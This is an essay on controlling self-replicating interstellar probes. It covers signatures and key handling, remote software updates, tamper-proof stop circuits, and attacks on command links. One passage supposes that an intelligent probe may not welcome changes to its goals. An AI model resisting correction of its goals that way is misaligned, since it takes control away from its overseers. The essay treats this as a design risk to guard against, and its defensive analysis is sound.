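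More distant colonies could use a chain of hashes. Home starts with a secret number, hashes it 100,000 times, and stores the final result in every probe. Each century it releases the value one step earlier in the chain, and the probe checks that hashing this value gives the last one it accepted. The chain lasts ten million years, and a probe that missed nine values hashes the next one ten times. A released value is weaker evidence than a signed reply because a relay could store several values and release them slowly after home stops sending.

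### Cryptography that has to last

Over thousands of years, the main danger is that someone finds a faster method than guessing. Most signatures in use today depend on RSA or elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. NIST, the US standards agency, is replacing them, and *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out its plan. The agency will disallow the old methods after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

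The replacements for signatures fall into two main families. One uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The other uses only hash functions. The simplest hash-based signature is the stop code repeated 256 times. Home prepares 256 pairs of secret numbers and publishes the hash of each number. To sign an order, it computes the order's 256-bit hash and reveals one number from each pair, the first if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Each set of pairs can safely sign only one order, because a second signature would reveal more of the secrets. The standards therefore join many sets in a tree of hashes, so that one short public key covers them all.

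NIST approved a scheme of this kind, LMS, in 2020. The signer has to record which sets it has used, because reusing one can let others forge orders. SLH-DSA, which NIST finalized in August 2024, doesn't need this record but has longer signatures.

| Check | What it depends on | Bits added to the order | Time at one bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-use stop code | Hash function | 256 | 4 minutes |
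| ECDSA P-256 | Elliptic curve | 512 | 9 minutes |
| FN-DSA-512 | Lattice | 5,328 | 1.5 hours |
| LMS, 1,024 orders per key | Hash function | 11,616 | 3.2 hours |
| ML-DSA-65 | Lattice | 26,472 | 7.4 hours |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash function | 62,848 | 17.5 hours |

The last three are longer than the 10,000 bits allowed earlier for an entire stop order, so 2.8 hours is realistic only with one of the shorter checks. At one error per million bits, the longest, SLH-DSA, would arrive intact only about 94 percent of the time. LMS seems best for an institution that issues few orders and can keep accurate records for centuries.

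In 2026, AI models made it much harder to predict how long a cryptographic scheme will stay secure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had halved the effective key size of HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review for NIST. The attack took the model about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme. The same month, *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) described a benchmark in which each of five models broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes that had no known practical break.

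In November, Anthropic's unreleased models found a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, the type behind ML-DSA and FN-DSA. It poses no practical threat. The independent cryptographers' group CIRG estimates in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard versions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm is useful only when the lattice's components are far larger than the sizes of 256 to 1,024 in the standards. But its running time grows only about as fast as n^(log n), where n is that size, so enlarging the components adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects the attack to improve. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math*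 (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less confidence that structured lattices will stay secure over time.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not said which schemes are affected, only that NIST's post-quantum standards are not. The Hacker News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) that Mozilla understands the discovery is a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key system and needs no quantum computer. Google's Chrome browser will stop accepting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys in March 2027, though Johnson (2026) notes in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that Google gave no reason. A probe launched in November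 2026 with only an ECDSA key might therefore have needed a new key within weeks.

Hash functions look sturdier than public-key systems. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, explains that public-key systems need a neat mathematical structure with a hidden way to reverse the computation, and cryptographers have found only a handful of these. Designers of hash functions and ciphers can make them as messy as they like. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, is confident that AI language models will not break any established hash function or cipher, partly because nearly all attacks are variations on one technique that researchers have explored thoroughly. This argument is fairly convincing for the coming decades, but a 10,000-year flight leaves a lot of time for someone to invent another technique.

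A design can also be unsound even if its hash function is sound. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents attack published cryptographic constructions and found that eight failed at their stated settings or did not meet their stated claims, although the assumptions they relied on held. One was a signature scheme whose hash step gave two different messages the same result, so a signature on one would also be valid for the other. The stop code is attractive partly because it adds so little to the hash that could be designed wrongly.

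CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and making each easy to replace. An article in The Space Review similarly proposes sealing space records with both a classical and a post-quantum signature. A probe could require both an ML-DSA and an LMS signature on every update. The two signatures would take 10.6 hours to send. If each scheme had an independent 10 percent chance of failing during the flight, the chance of both failing would be 1 percent. However, losing either key would block all updates. For a stop order, a hash-based check alone is probably enough.

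Similar work has started on spacecraft standards. *End-to-End Quantum-Safe Security for Satellite Data Links (E2EQSS)* adds post-quantum key exchange and signatures to SDLS, which currently relies only on shared keys.

### Replacing a key

No single key should have to last for a whole flight. To replace one, home can generate a new pair of keys, write an order such as "from number 5,000 on, accept this public key instead," and sign the order with the old private key. The probe checks the signature with the old public key, stores the new one, and ignores the old one from then on.

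A probe that has missed several key replacements needs the whole chain in order. With a new key every 20 years, a probe that first listens after 10,000 years needs 500 links, and the LMS signatures alone would take 67 days to send at one bit per second. Home could shorten this by keeping a separate root key, used only to certify the current key. The probe would then need only the latest certificate, but the root key would have to survive the 10,000 years.

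Replacing a key does little good if the signature algorithm has been broken, because anyone who can forge signatures can also sign a replacement key. The probe therefore needs programs for checking two or three different kinds of signature from the start.

An old key is still dangerous after it has been replaced, because someone who steals it can name a false successor, and a probe that was dormant when the real replacement was sent may accept it. To prevent this, home can install each key together with the hash of the next one. A thief with the first private key still can't appoint a successor, because the thief's public key won't match the stored hash. If a probe receives two conflicting successors, both with valid signatures, someone else must have the key, and the probe should accept only the stop code until a message signed with a separate root key resolves the conflict.

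A key may also leak before launch. *OTAR resistant to evil launchers* considers launch staff who copy a spacecraft's secret keys, and proposes a secure way to replace those keys by radio afterwards.

If a key is stolen, home has to tell the probe to stop trusting it, without waiting for the probe to ask. A computer on the internet can look up whether a certificate is still valid, and FHNW's *End to End Quantum Safe Security for Satellite Data Links E2EQSS* (2025) includes this kind of online check in a design for satellites. A probe light-years away can't rely on such a check because the answer would take years to arrive.

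How long the stolen key remains useful depends on where the theft happens. Suppose a thief at home steals the key to a probe 100 light-years away, and people at home notice two years later. The revocation reaches the probe 102 years after the theft, but the thief's orders take 100 years to arrive, so the probe could obey them for only two years. If someone near the probe instead works out the private key from the public one, news of this takes 100 years to reach home and the revocation takes another 100, so the forger can issue orders for 200 years.

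Keys that expire give some protection if an enemy blocks the revocation. The root key's holders send a renewal every few decades, and the current key lapses when renewals stop arriving. The holders don't need to wait for replies, so the method works at any distance. But a probe that loses contact for too long will accept no orders except the stop code.

### One signature from several holders

If one person holds the private key, that person can sign an order without the agreement of a quorum. The simplest way to enforce a quorum is to give the probe seven public keys and have it count the valid signatures. But three LMS signatures take 9.7 hours to send at one bit per second, and home has to tell the probe whenever a holder's key changes.

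A threshold signature needs only one public key. It builds on secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 5, and a dealer hides it in the curve

f(x) = 5 + 2x + x².

The first of seven holders gets f(1) = 8, the second f(2) = 13, the third f(3) = 20, and so on. Any three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can recover the secret, f(0). The first three would calculate 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 24 − 39 + 20 = 5. In a real system, the numbers are very large and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. Two holders then learn nothing about the secret, because every possible secret has a curve that fits their two points.

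In a threshold signature, the secret is a private key that the holders never assemble. Each holder uses one share to compute part of the signature. Combining the parts, with weights like the 3, −3 and 1 above, gives a single signature that the probe checks like any other. Home can have one key for stop orders and another, with a larger quorum, for updates.

Partial signatures are easiest to combine into one with elliptic curves, which quantum computers could break. Hash-based signatures lack the structure needed for this, so a quorum using them may have to send separate signatures. The one-use stop code needs only secret sharing. Three holders must reassemble the number in one place, but that matters much less when they are about to broadcast it.

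The holders can also renew their shares without changing the key. They add a random curve that passes through zero at x = 0, which changes every share but not the secret. An authority could go through 500 handovers without sending the probe a message about any of them. But old shares from the same period still work together, so every retiring holder has to destroy their share. Three retired holders who secretly kept their shares could still stop the fleet, and so could anyone who found those shares a thousand years later.

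## Sending new instructions across light-years

A valid signature shows who sent an update, but not whether it will work. A stop order only triggers a switch that the builders tested before launch. An update is far larger, and it puts new software on a probe that controllers haven't seen for years or centuries and whose memory may have partly failed. It can also do more lasting harm, because a probe that stops by mistake may still receive commands, while a bad update can disable the receiver that controllers need to correct the problem.

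Engineers also have to work from old information. Suppose a probe at Alpha Centauri reports its condition, and engineers at home take two years to write and test a patch. The patch arrives 10.8 years after the report left. If each year brings a 1 percent chance of a fault that makes the patch unusable, the patch has about a 10 percent chance of failing. At 100 light-years the gap is 202 years, and the chance of failure is 87 percent. An update should therefore list the hardware and software it assumes, so that the probe can compare the list with its actual condition before installing anything. (The figures for interstellar probes here are original calculations unless a source is named.)

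### From the test bench to the probe

Engineers would ideally test an update on an identical probe kept at home, where they can disable the parts that have failed on the distant one. The Voyager team has used one spacecraft as a testbed for the other. In 2022, the computer that keeps Voyager 1's antenna pointed at Earth began writing some commands into its memory instead of carrying them out. Engineers fixed the problem but never found its cause, so they wrote a patch to protect both spacecraft. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager Team Focuses on Software Patch, Thrusters* (2023) reports a risk that the patch could overwrite essential code. The team spent months checking it and chose to send it to Voyager 2 first, because Voyager 1 is farther out and its data are more valuable. They planned to read back the memory on October 20 to check that the patch was in the right place, then test the patch eight days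 later.

Reading back the memory of a probe at Alpha Centauri would take 8.8 years, so the probe has to check updates itself. It collects the blocks of the update in spare memory, confirms that none are missing or damaged, and checks the signature. An update that passes these checks can still be unsafe to run, as the loss of the Viking 1 lander on Mars seems to show. Controllers sent the lander a new routine for charging its aging batteries. According to AMSAT, the lander stored the routine in temporary memory and an error check found it correct, but all communication stopped when controllers ordered the lander to move it into operational memory. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) dates the loss to November 1982 and describes months of unanswered commands, but doesn't give a cause.

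A safer method is to install the complete new version beside the old one and change only the setting that determines which one starts. The probe then runs the new version on trial, with a timer in a separate circuit. The circuit restarts the old version unless the new one passes a set of tests in time. The most important tests are whether the probe can still point its antenna at home, decode a recorded message and respond to a practice stop order. The probe shouldn't launch any copies of itself during the trial, because restoring the old software won't bring them back. This method takes twice the memory, but the probe can recover from a bad update without waiting for help.

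### Repairing Voyager 1's memory

Engineers can sometimes succeed without most of these precautions. On November 14, 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data but still received commands. The fault was in the flight data subsystem, the computer that packages measurements and status reports for the transmitter. According to EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft*, the team couldn't switch to the backup because its memory had failed in 1981. On March 1, 2024, they sent a "poke," a command that made the computer jump to a different point in its program. Two days later, part of the signal looked different, and an engineer worked out that it was a copy of the computer's entire memory.

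NASA (2024) reported that about 3 percent of that memory was corrupt, probably because a single chip had failed. The memory holds 8,192 words of 16 bits each, and each chip stores one bit from each of 256 words, so one failed chip would corrupt 256 words.

No free space was large enough for all of the affected code, so the engineers split it into sections, stored these in different places, and updated references elsewhere in memory to the code's old addresses, as JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) explains. They started with the code that packages engineering data and sent it on April 18. The signal took 22.5 hours each way. On April 20, the team saw readable status reports for the first time in five months. A second round of commands on May 19 immediately restored two of the four science instruments, and by June 13 all four were returning usable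 data, according to JPL's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments* (2024).

SpaceNews quotes the project scientist, Linda Spilker, calling this the first flight software update to a spacecraft in interstellar space, though the patch for Voyager 2 the previous October seems to be an earlier example. One of JPL's chief engineers told EEJournal that the development tools, test hardware and emulators no longer exist, so the team checked its new code "by inspection only." This was a reasonable risk because the spacecraft was already returning nothing useful, but it would be reckless on a healthy probe. The lessons may soon be useful again, as *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) reports that the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, compared the data outage of November 2026 to this earlier fault.

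The Voyager 1 repair took at least three exchanges with the spacecraft, one to read the memory and two to move code. The signals for these exchanges spent about six days in transit, and would spend 26 years if the probe were at Alpha Centauri. An interstellar probe should therefore send a copy of the affected memory with its first report of a fault, and carry a program that can move code out of failed memory by itself.

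### By radio or by courier

A 10-megabyte patch is 80 million bits, so sending it at one bit per second takes 2.5 years. Sending it three times to guard against errors takes 7.6 years. Gertz and Marcy argue that a link can't carry many more bits than the number of photons it delivers. The laser described earlier delivers about 36 photons per second at Alpha Centauri, so better coding might raise its rate to about 36 bits per second. Their chain of 420 relays could carry about 176,000 bits per second with similar equipment.

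| File | One bit per second | 36 bits per second | 176,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 words lost on Voyager 1 | 68 minutes | 2 minutes | under a second |
| 10-megabyte patch | 2.5 years | 26 days | 8 minutes |
| 100-gigabyte complete system | 25,000 years | 700 years | 53 days |

Small repairs are practical over almost any link, but replacing all of an intelligent probe's software may not be. Large files could instead travel on the 0.1c courier craft that Barlow calls "fast packets," between colonies equipped to send and receive them.

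A courier is slower than a signal but delivers everything at once. It arrives before the end of a radio transmission if

8B/R > d/v − d/c,

where d is the distance and v is the courier's speed. At 0.1c over 10 light-years, the right-hand side is 90 years. A link of one bit per second can send 355 megabytes in that time, so the courier is faster for anything larger. Over ten times the distance, the same radio equipment manages only a hundredth of the data rate and the courier falls 900 years behind the signal, so the break-even size drops to about 36 megabytes. *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of the ways in which astronomers might detect other civilizations, makes the same point in general terms: *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives the data rate of a physical message as proportional to 1/d, while a beam's falls with 1/d². A courier also doesn't need anyone to be listening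 at the moment it arrives.

Couriers also have an advantage in energy use. *Interstellar communication. IV. Benchmarking information carriers* (2017) assumes a storage density of 10²³ bits per gram, which gives about 10¹¹ bits for each joule spent on reaching 0.1c. *Inscribed Matter Communication* (2016) cites a result that, over 10,000 light-years, physical messages could be 10¹⁵ times as energy-efficient as radiated ones. These comparisons probably overstate the efficiency of a courier that has to stop, because it also needs a way to brake. Hippke, Leyland and Learned (2017), in *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes*, find that shielding and spare copies of the data add negligible weight below 0.2c. They also find that, unlike other receivers, a light receiver placed where a star's gravity focuses the beam can match a courier's bandwidth. A settled colony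 might be able to build such a receiver.

The main drawback of couriers is delay. A courier that crosses 100 light-years at 0.1c arrives with software that is a thousand years old. Radio can partly make up for this, since a patch sent 900 years after the courier's departure arrives at the same time. Couriers therefore seem best for large libraries of software, with radio carrying the latest corrections and the order to install. Couriers can't help a probe that is in flight or has just arrived, because it has no equipment to catch them.

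However updates travel, they carry the risk of mutations and computer viruses that worries Barlow. A probe that accepts updates can pick up a new fault mid-mission, and if it also relays updates to its offspring, the fault can spread at the speed of light rather than the speed of the probes. An honest mistake would spread as fast as a malicious update.

### Versions that fall out of step

Even two computers on one spacecraft can end up with different settings. Mars Global Surveyor, which NASA launched in 1996, had two redundant control systems that were meant to be identical. Starting in September 2005, operators updated an antenna setting on the two systems at different times and with slightly different precision, according to the review board's report, NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007). The difference was harmless. Operators later noticed it and sent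 a correction in June 2006, but the correction went to the wrong memory addresses. It disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the direction in which the antenna would point in an emergency.

The damage went unnoticed for five months. On November 2, a routine command drove a solar panel against its stop, and the spacecraft turned to its emergency orientation, which exposed one battery to the Sun. The battery overheated, the software treated this as overcharging and stopped charging it, and both batteries were probably empty within 12 hours. The antenna was pointing away from Earth, so controllers couldn't see what was happening. A month's trial wouldn't have revealed the fault unless it included a practice emergency. The board found that the team had followed its procedures but that the procedures were inadequate. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft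 Loss* mentions a recommendation to review non-routine changes to stored data more thoroughly before sending them.

Systems in a settled region will always be running different versions of their instructions, because a change sent from home reaches each system in a different year. Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose three systems, A, B and C, all run version 1. A is 10 light-years from home, and B and C are each 20. Messages to C normally go through a relay at B, which is 15 light-years from C, so they travel 35 light-years in total. In year 0, home sends version 2 to all three systems by the usual routes. In year 8, engineers at home find a serious flaw in version 2 and use a new transmitter to send version 3 directly to each system.

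| Year | What arrives | A runs | B runs | C runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Version 2 at A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | Version 3 at A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | Version 2 at B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 28 | Version 3 at B and C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 35 | Version 2 at C | 3 | 3 | 3, or 2 if C installs whatever arrives last |

From year 20 to year 28, the three systems run three different versions, so each must be able to read messages in the other two systems' formats. In year 35, C receives version 2, a genuine, correctly signed update that would bring back the flaw. If every update carries a version number and C installs only versions higher than its own, it rejects version 2 and stays on version 3.

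That rule works when each update is a complete replacement. To save transmission time, home may instead send version 3 as a list of changes to version 2. C can't use the list in year 28 because it hasn't yet received version 2, so it must store the list until year 35. If C then applied the earlier rule for orders, which rejects any sequence number that isn't higher than the last, it would discard version 2 when it arrived. Software updates therefore need their own numbering, and each one must identify the version it builds on. If version 2 never arrives, C can request a copy from B, which takes 30 years.

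Home could also set a date for every system to switch, such as year 40. This helps when an update changes the format neighboring systems use to communicate, but A has to wait 30 years to apply an update it could have used in year 10. The switch also fails at any system that missed the message or has lost track of the date. After the memory repair, Voyager 1's engineers still had to resynchronize the timekeeping software in its three computers so that commands would run at the right time.

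### Keeping old flaws from coming back

A probe could reinstall an older, flawed version of its software if a relay resends it by mistake or someone sends it deliberately to restore the flaw. The probe can prevent this by storing the minimum allowed version number in a counter that can only increase, and rejecting any version below it.

The probe should raise its minimum version number only after a new version passes its trial, so that it can still return to the older version if the trial fails. While version 3 is on trial, the minimum stays at 2. Once version 3 passes, the minimum becomes 3. If engineers later decide that version 2 was better, they can send its code again as version 4.

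Old flaws can also return through copies. A self-replicating probe builds each copy from a stored template, and an update that changes only the parent's running software leaves that template unchanged. Every new copy then starts with version 1 and a minimum version number of 1, so it would accept the flawed version 2. The parent should update the template, including its minimum version number, before it resumes building.

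Copies already in flight are harder to update. In Barlow's fleet a probe may travel for 10,000 years, so its software could be 500 updates behind on arrival if home issues one every 20 years. The parent can estimate when each copy will arrive and time a transmission of the current version to reach it soon afterward. If the new arrival has to request the update, the reply takes up to 200 years. That still fits within Barlow's 1,000 years of construction, and the new colony can survey the system in the meantime, as long as it doesn't start building copies before it has the update.

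### One version or several

If every probe runs the same software, engineers have only one design to test, and any two probes can read each other's messages. But a single mistake can affect the entire fleet. Suppose each version has a 1 percent chance of a hidden fault that disables every probe running it. With one version, the chance of losing the whole fleet is 1 percent. With five independent versions, each on a fifth of the fleet, it is 1 in 10 billion. Using more versions makes some loss more likely and total loss much less likely, but the expected loss is still 1 percent of the fleet.

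Using a variety of versions is much less attractive if the fault makes probes replicate out of control, because one bad version is then enough to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one of five is bad is 4.9 percent. The choice depends on whether the designers are more worried about the mission failing or about losing control of it. For a self-replicating fleet, losing control seems worse.

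The arithmetic also overstates the benefit of variety. Teams that write separate versions from the same specification can make the same mistakes, so the faults won't be fully independent. Five versions need five sets of tests and form ten pairs that must be able to communicate. If two releases of each are in use at once, there are ten designs and 45 pairs. A team overstretched by this work may well let more faults through.

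Staged release keeps one design but doesn't install it everywhere at once. If operators at home first try an update for a year at a colony 10 light-years away, they get the result in year 21 and can then send the update to everyone else. A colony 100 light-years away receives it in year 121 instead of year 100, a relatively small delay, but a colony 20 light-years away has to wait about twice as long. Operators can reduce the harm of waiting by immediately sending a short order to pause replication, then testing the update while no new copies are leaving.

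A relay tree can run the stages with much less delay. Each relay installs the update, runs it for a year, and forwards it only if it works properly. In a chain with 100-light-year hops, this adds nine years for a colony 1,000 light-years away, and a fault that appears within the year goes no farther than the first relay. Barlow's plan also includes "end nodes", colonies that build a factory and explore but never send out probes. They are good places for the earliest trials because a bad update there can't spread through copying.

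Staging won't catch a fault that stays hidden longer than the trial, as the Mars Global Surveyor fault might have. It also lets every relay hold back a correction, so colonies need a second route for updates as well as for orders. Still, for most updates, a single design released in stages looks better than several designs, because it limits the spread of a mistake without creating more chances to make one.

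### What no update should change

Some parts of a probe shouldn't be open to updates. The clearest case is the equipment for stop orders: a receiver, a circuit that checks the stop code, and a switch that cuts power to the assembler and the factory. If ordinary updates could alter these, one mistake could leave people at home with no way to stop the probe. The timer that restarts the old software and the counter that holds the minimum version number need the same protection.

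A small rescue program in read-only memory would also help if both the new and the old versions fail. This program would be the oldest software on board, so it should be unable to build anything and limited to keeping the probe safe, pointing the antenna at home, listening, and installing an update that meets the minimum version number.

However, nobody can repair a fixed part. STEREO's unchangeable timer was useful after launch but had become a hazard eight years later, and a fixed check for stop codes becomes dangerous if someone finds a way to break its hash function. Fixed parts should therefore be few and simple. Designers could also install two stop circuits with different designs, either of which can halt the probe. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing when needed, both fail only once in 10,000 times, but having two circuits also makes an accidental stop more likely.

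Navigation, science and most of the factory's software should remain open to updates, because new discoveries are most likely to affect them. Limits on replication are harder to decide, because people at home may want to tighten them after learning more, but an update that loosens them could do enormous harm. The fixed circuit could store a maximum number of copies that updates can lower but never raise. Changes to a probe's goals need at least the larger quorum, and an intelligent probe may not welcome them no matter who signs them.

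A probe's copies do not automatically inherit this protection. Even if no update can change the circuit in one probe, a corrupted template could omit it from the copies. Each parent probe should therefore send a test stop order to every finished copy and fuel it for launch only if the copy's factory equipment shuts down. The parent's fixed circuit, rather than its updatable software, should control the fuel valve.

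## Forged orders and stolen control

Any channel that lets home stop or change a probe is also worth attacking. NSTAC, a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications, notes that satellite operators take special care over two risks: a false command from outside, and interference that keeps a spacecraft from carrying out genuine ones. Probes face both. Spoofing means making a probe accept a forged message as coming from home, while hijacking means gaining real control of the probe or of the channel that commands it. How far an attacker gets depends mostly on what the attacker already has:

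| The attacker has | What still protects the fleet | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only a transmitter | Signatures and sequence numbers | Neither prevents jamming |
| A captured probe | Signing keys that never leave home | Recall of that probe |
| A relay | Signatures, and routes around the relay | Trust that the relay passes everything on |
| A stolen key | A quorum, a quick warning, a delay before updates take effect | The signature check |
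| Lawful authority, used wrongly | Limits that no order can change | The signature check, and the quorum if enough holders agree |

The figures for interstellar probes below are original calculations unless a source is named.

### Attackers with only a transmitter

A probe that checks signatures will reject forged orders, because an attacker without the key can't produce a valid signature. Many satellites have no such protection. Their command links have historically been unencrypted because few developers considered that anyone might exploit them, according to CSIS's *The Satellite Encryption Gap*.

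Academic researchers who examined the onboard software of three satellites in low Earth orbit found 13 vulnerabilities. The European Space Agency's OPS-SAT had one protected radio link and another that accepted commands from anyone. Flying Laptop, a German university satellite, apparently encrypted its commands without authenticating them. Encryption alone doesn't prove who sent a command. The researchers also asked developers about 17 satellites. Nine had some measure to keep outsiders from taking control and three had none. For the other five, developers didn't know or wouldn't say.

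An unprotected emergency receiver would leave a probe open to forged commands, as OPS-SAT was, even if the probe's main receiver used strong cryptography. But an attacker would find it much harder to reach the probe than a satellite in low orbit. A ground station for low orbit can cost less than $10,000, whereas only a large institution could build a transmitter that reaches Alpha Centauri.

The software that checks a spacecraft's commands may itself have flaws. CryptoLib is NASA software for SDLS, the link-security protocol described earlier. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46673* (2025), a public vulnerability record, reports that versions before 1.3.2 didn't check whether a link's security settings were in operation before using them, which might let someone bypass the protocol. In September 2025, the security company AISLE found another flaw, in CryptoLib's authentication code. AISLE's *Command Injection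 in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)* reports that an automated analyzer found the flaw after it had gone unnoticed for three years, and that the maintainers fixed it in four days. An attacker would have needed access to the computer running the software, and AISLE knows of no attack that used the flaw.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-21898* describes a more worrying kind of flaw, from January 2026, in the code that processes incoming data. CERT.hr rates it as reachable over a network without authentication. Version 1.4.3 of the software fixed it, along with a separate memory flaw described in the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22023 Detail*. *Burning, Trashing, Spacecraft Crashing* (Olchawa, Starcik and colleagues, 2025) presented a collection of flaws in space software. Thomson, who covered the talk for The Register, reports that an unauthenticated message could crash onboard software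 and, on a badly configured craft, erase the craft's keys. Developers have since fixed these flaws too.

A probe has to do some processing on every message before it can tell whether the message is genuine, so anyone with a transmitter could exploit a mistake in that part of the program without breaking the signature scheme. This favors the one-use stop code, which needs very little software to check. A fix written in four days would still take a century to reach a probe 100 light-years away, and once the fix is public, attackers can study it and send their own message at the same speed.

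An attacker without a key can also record genuine orders and replay them. The Aerospace Corporation warns that replaying even harmless commands can overload a spacecraft's systems and crash them. If the probe checks each order's sequence number before doing anything that takes much power, it wastes little on repeats.

Jamming is harder to prevent. The jammer normally has to be inside the beam of the probe's receiving dish, which is about 1.4 degrees wide for a dish like Voyager's, so it must be near Earth or close to the line between Earth and the probe. A jammer one light-year from the probe needs only a hundredth of the power that Earth uses from ten light-years away. A jammer that blocks every signal also blocks Earth's "yes", so a fleet with a silence rule will still stop eventually, after 1,000 years under Barlow's limit. Such a long limit keeps a jammer from shutting down a healthy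 mission, but it also lets a jammer keep a faulty mission running for the full 1,000 years.

### Captured probes and hostile relays

If home signs its orders digitally, capturing one probe doesn't let the captor command the others. But home has lost the captured probe for good, because the captor can disconnect its receiver and stop circuit. If that probe can still replicate, the captor can use it to build a fleet that home can't control.

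The captor can also use the probe's own key to sign false reports, which operators at home would accept as genuine. The captor could hide the capture for decades, or report a runaway fault in a healthy neighboring colony so that the operators stop it with a valid order. They can guard against this by pausing a colony first and shutting it down permanently only after two unrelated colonies have confirmed the fault.

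A hostile relay can't alter a signed order, but it can withhold a stop order while passing on each "yes", so the colonies beyond it keep building. Home can counter this by no longer sending "yes" to any colony it has ordered to stop. Because the relay can't forge a fresh "yes", the silence rule then shuts those colonies down, though perhaps 1,000 years late. This works best when each "yes" is a signed reply to a new random number from the colony, rather than a value from a hash chain.

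### Intruders at home

Breaking into the facility that sends a probe its orders may be much easier than reaching the probe. The best-known suspected case involves two American Earth-observation satellites. SpaceRef's *2011 Report to Congress of the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2011) reprints the official account. Landsat-7 experienced at least 12 minutes of interference in October 2007 and again in July 2008, and Terra experienced at least two minutes in June 2008 and nine that October. According to the commission, those responsible for both Terra incidents gained the ability to command the satellite but sent it no orders. In the July 2008 incident, those responsible did not gain the ability to command Landsat-7.

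NASA and the US Geological Survey confirmed that something suspicious had happened. NASA also said that nobody had successfully sent Terra a command or captured its data, according to Redmond Magazine's *China Asserts No Involvement in US Satellite Hacks* (2011). Almost everything else is in dispute. Grego argues in *Hacked Satellites?* (2011) that the incidents may not have been hacking. The commission and the head of US Strategic Command both said they had no specific evidence of who was responsible, and China denied involvement. Earlier drafts of the report traced the interference to a ground station in Norway (The Register, 2011), but the station's operator said it had found no sign of an intrusion.

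The case is therefore not evidence that anyone can hijack a spacecraft, let alone one that accepts only signed commands, but it does show how slowly operators may notice a problem. They discovered the 2007 interference with Landsat-7 only after a similar event nine months later. An intruder who stole a probe's key and went unnoticed that long would have a nine-month head start on any warning.

The attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, is much better documented and more closely resembles the hijacking of a recall channel. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), an intruder got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems. The intruder then sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many modems at once. The commands overwrote essential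 data, and tens of thousands of modems across Europe went offline. The outage cut off remote control of a fifth of the wind turbines that Enercon operated in Germany, according to a paper cited by Aerospace America.

BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency* reports that Britain, the European Union and the United States attributed the attack to Russia. The technical details are less settled. Viasat's overview doesn't mention malware, but the security company SentinelOne identified AcidRain, a program that wipes modems, and reported that Viasat had confirmed AcidRain was consistent with the attack. Viasat has not published logs or a complete forensic report.

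Viasat found no sign that the attacker had compromised the satellite. The attacker didn't need to, because the modems accepted commands that came through the proper channel. A probe would do the same if an intruder could get home's equipment to sign an order. Home should therefore keep its signing keys on machines with no connection to the network that transmits orders, and divide the keys among several holders. After the attack, some modems recovered with an update sent by satellite, a factory reset could restore the rest, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. Nobody can deliver a replacement to Alpha Centauri, so a probe would need the read-only rescue program described earlier to reset itself.

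A probe cannot distinguish a lawful holder who misuses a key from a thief who has stolen it. Requiring a quorum of key holders helps against one corrupt holder, but if enough holders collude, the only remaining protections are the probe's own judgment and a limit on what any order can do.

### The race after a key theft

When home learns that someone has stolen a key, it sends a warning to every probe. The thief's orders travel at the same speed, so each probe first hears from whoever has the shorter path or the earlier start. Suppose the thief transmits in year a from a place x light-years from the probe, and home sends its warning in year b from h light-years away. The forged order arrives first if

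a + x < b + h.

Take a colony 30 light-years from home that has a copy of the signing key so that it can direct nearby probes. In year 0, someone there copies the key and starts building a transmitter, which takes 20 years. The colony's operators notice at once and report the theft. Their report reaches home in year 30, and after a year of deliberation, home sends a warning in year 31. Three probes then hear the following:

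| Probe | Distance from thief | Distance from home | Forged order arrives | Warning arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on the far side of home | 70 light-years | 40 light-years | year 90 | year 71 |
| B, off to one side | 58.3 light-years | 50 light-years | year 78.3 | year 81 |
| C, beyond the colony | 30 light-years | 60 light-years | year 50 | year 91 |

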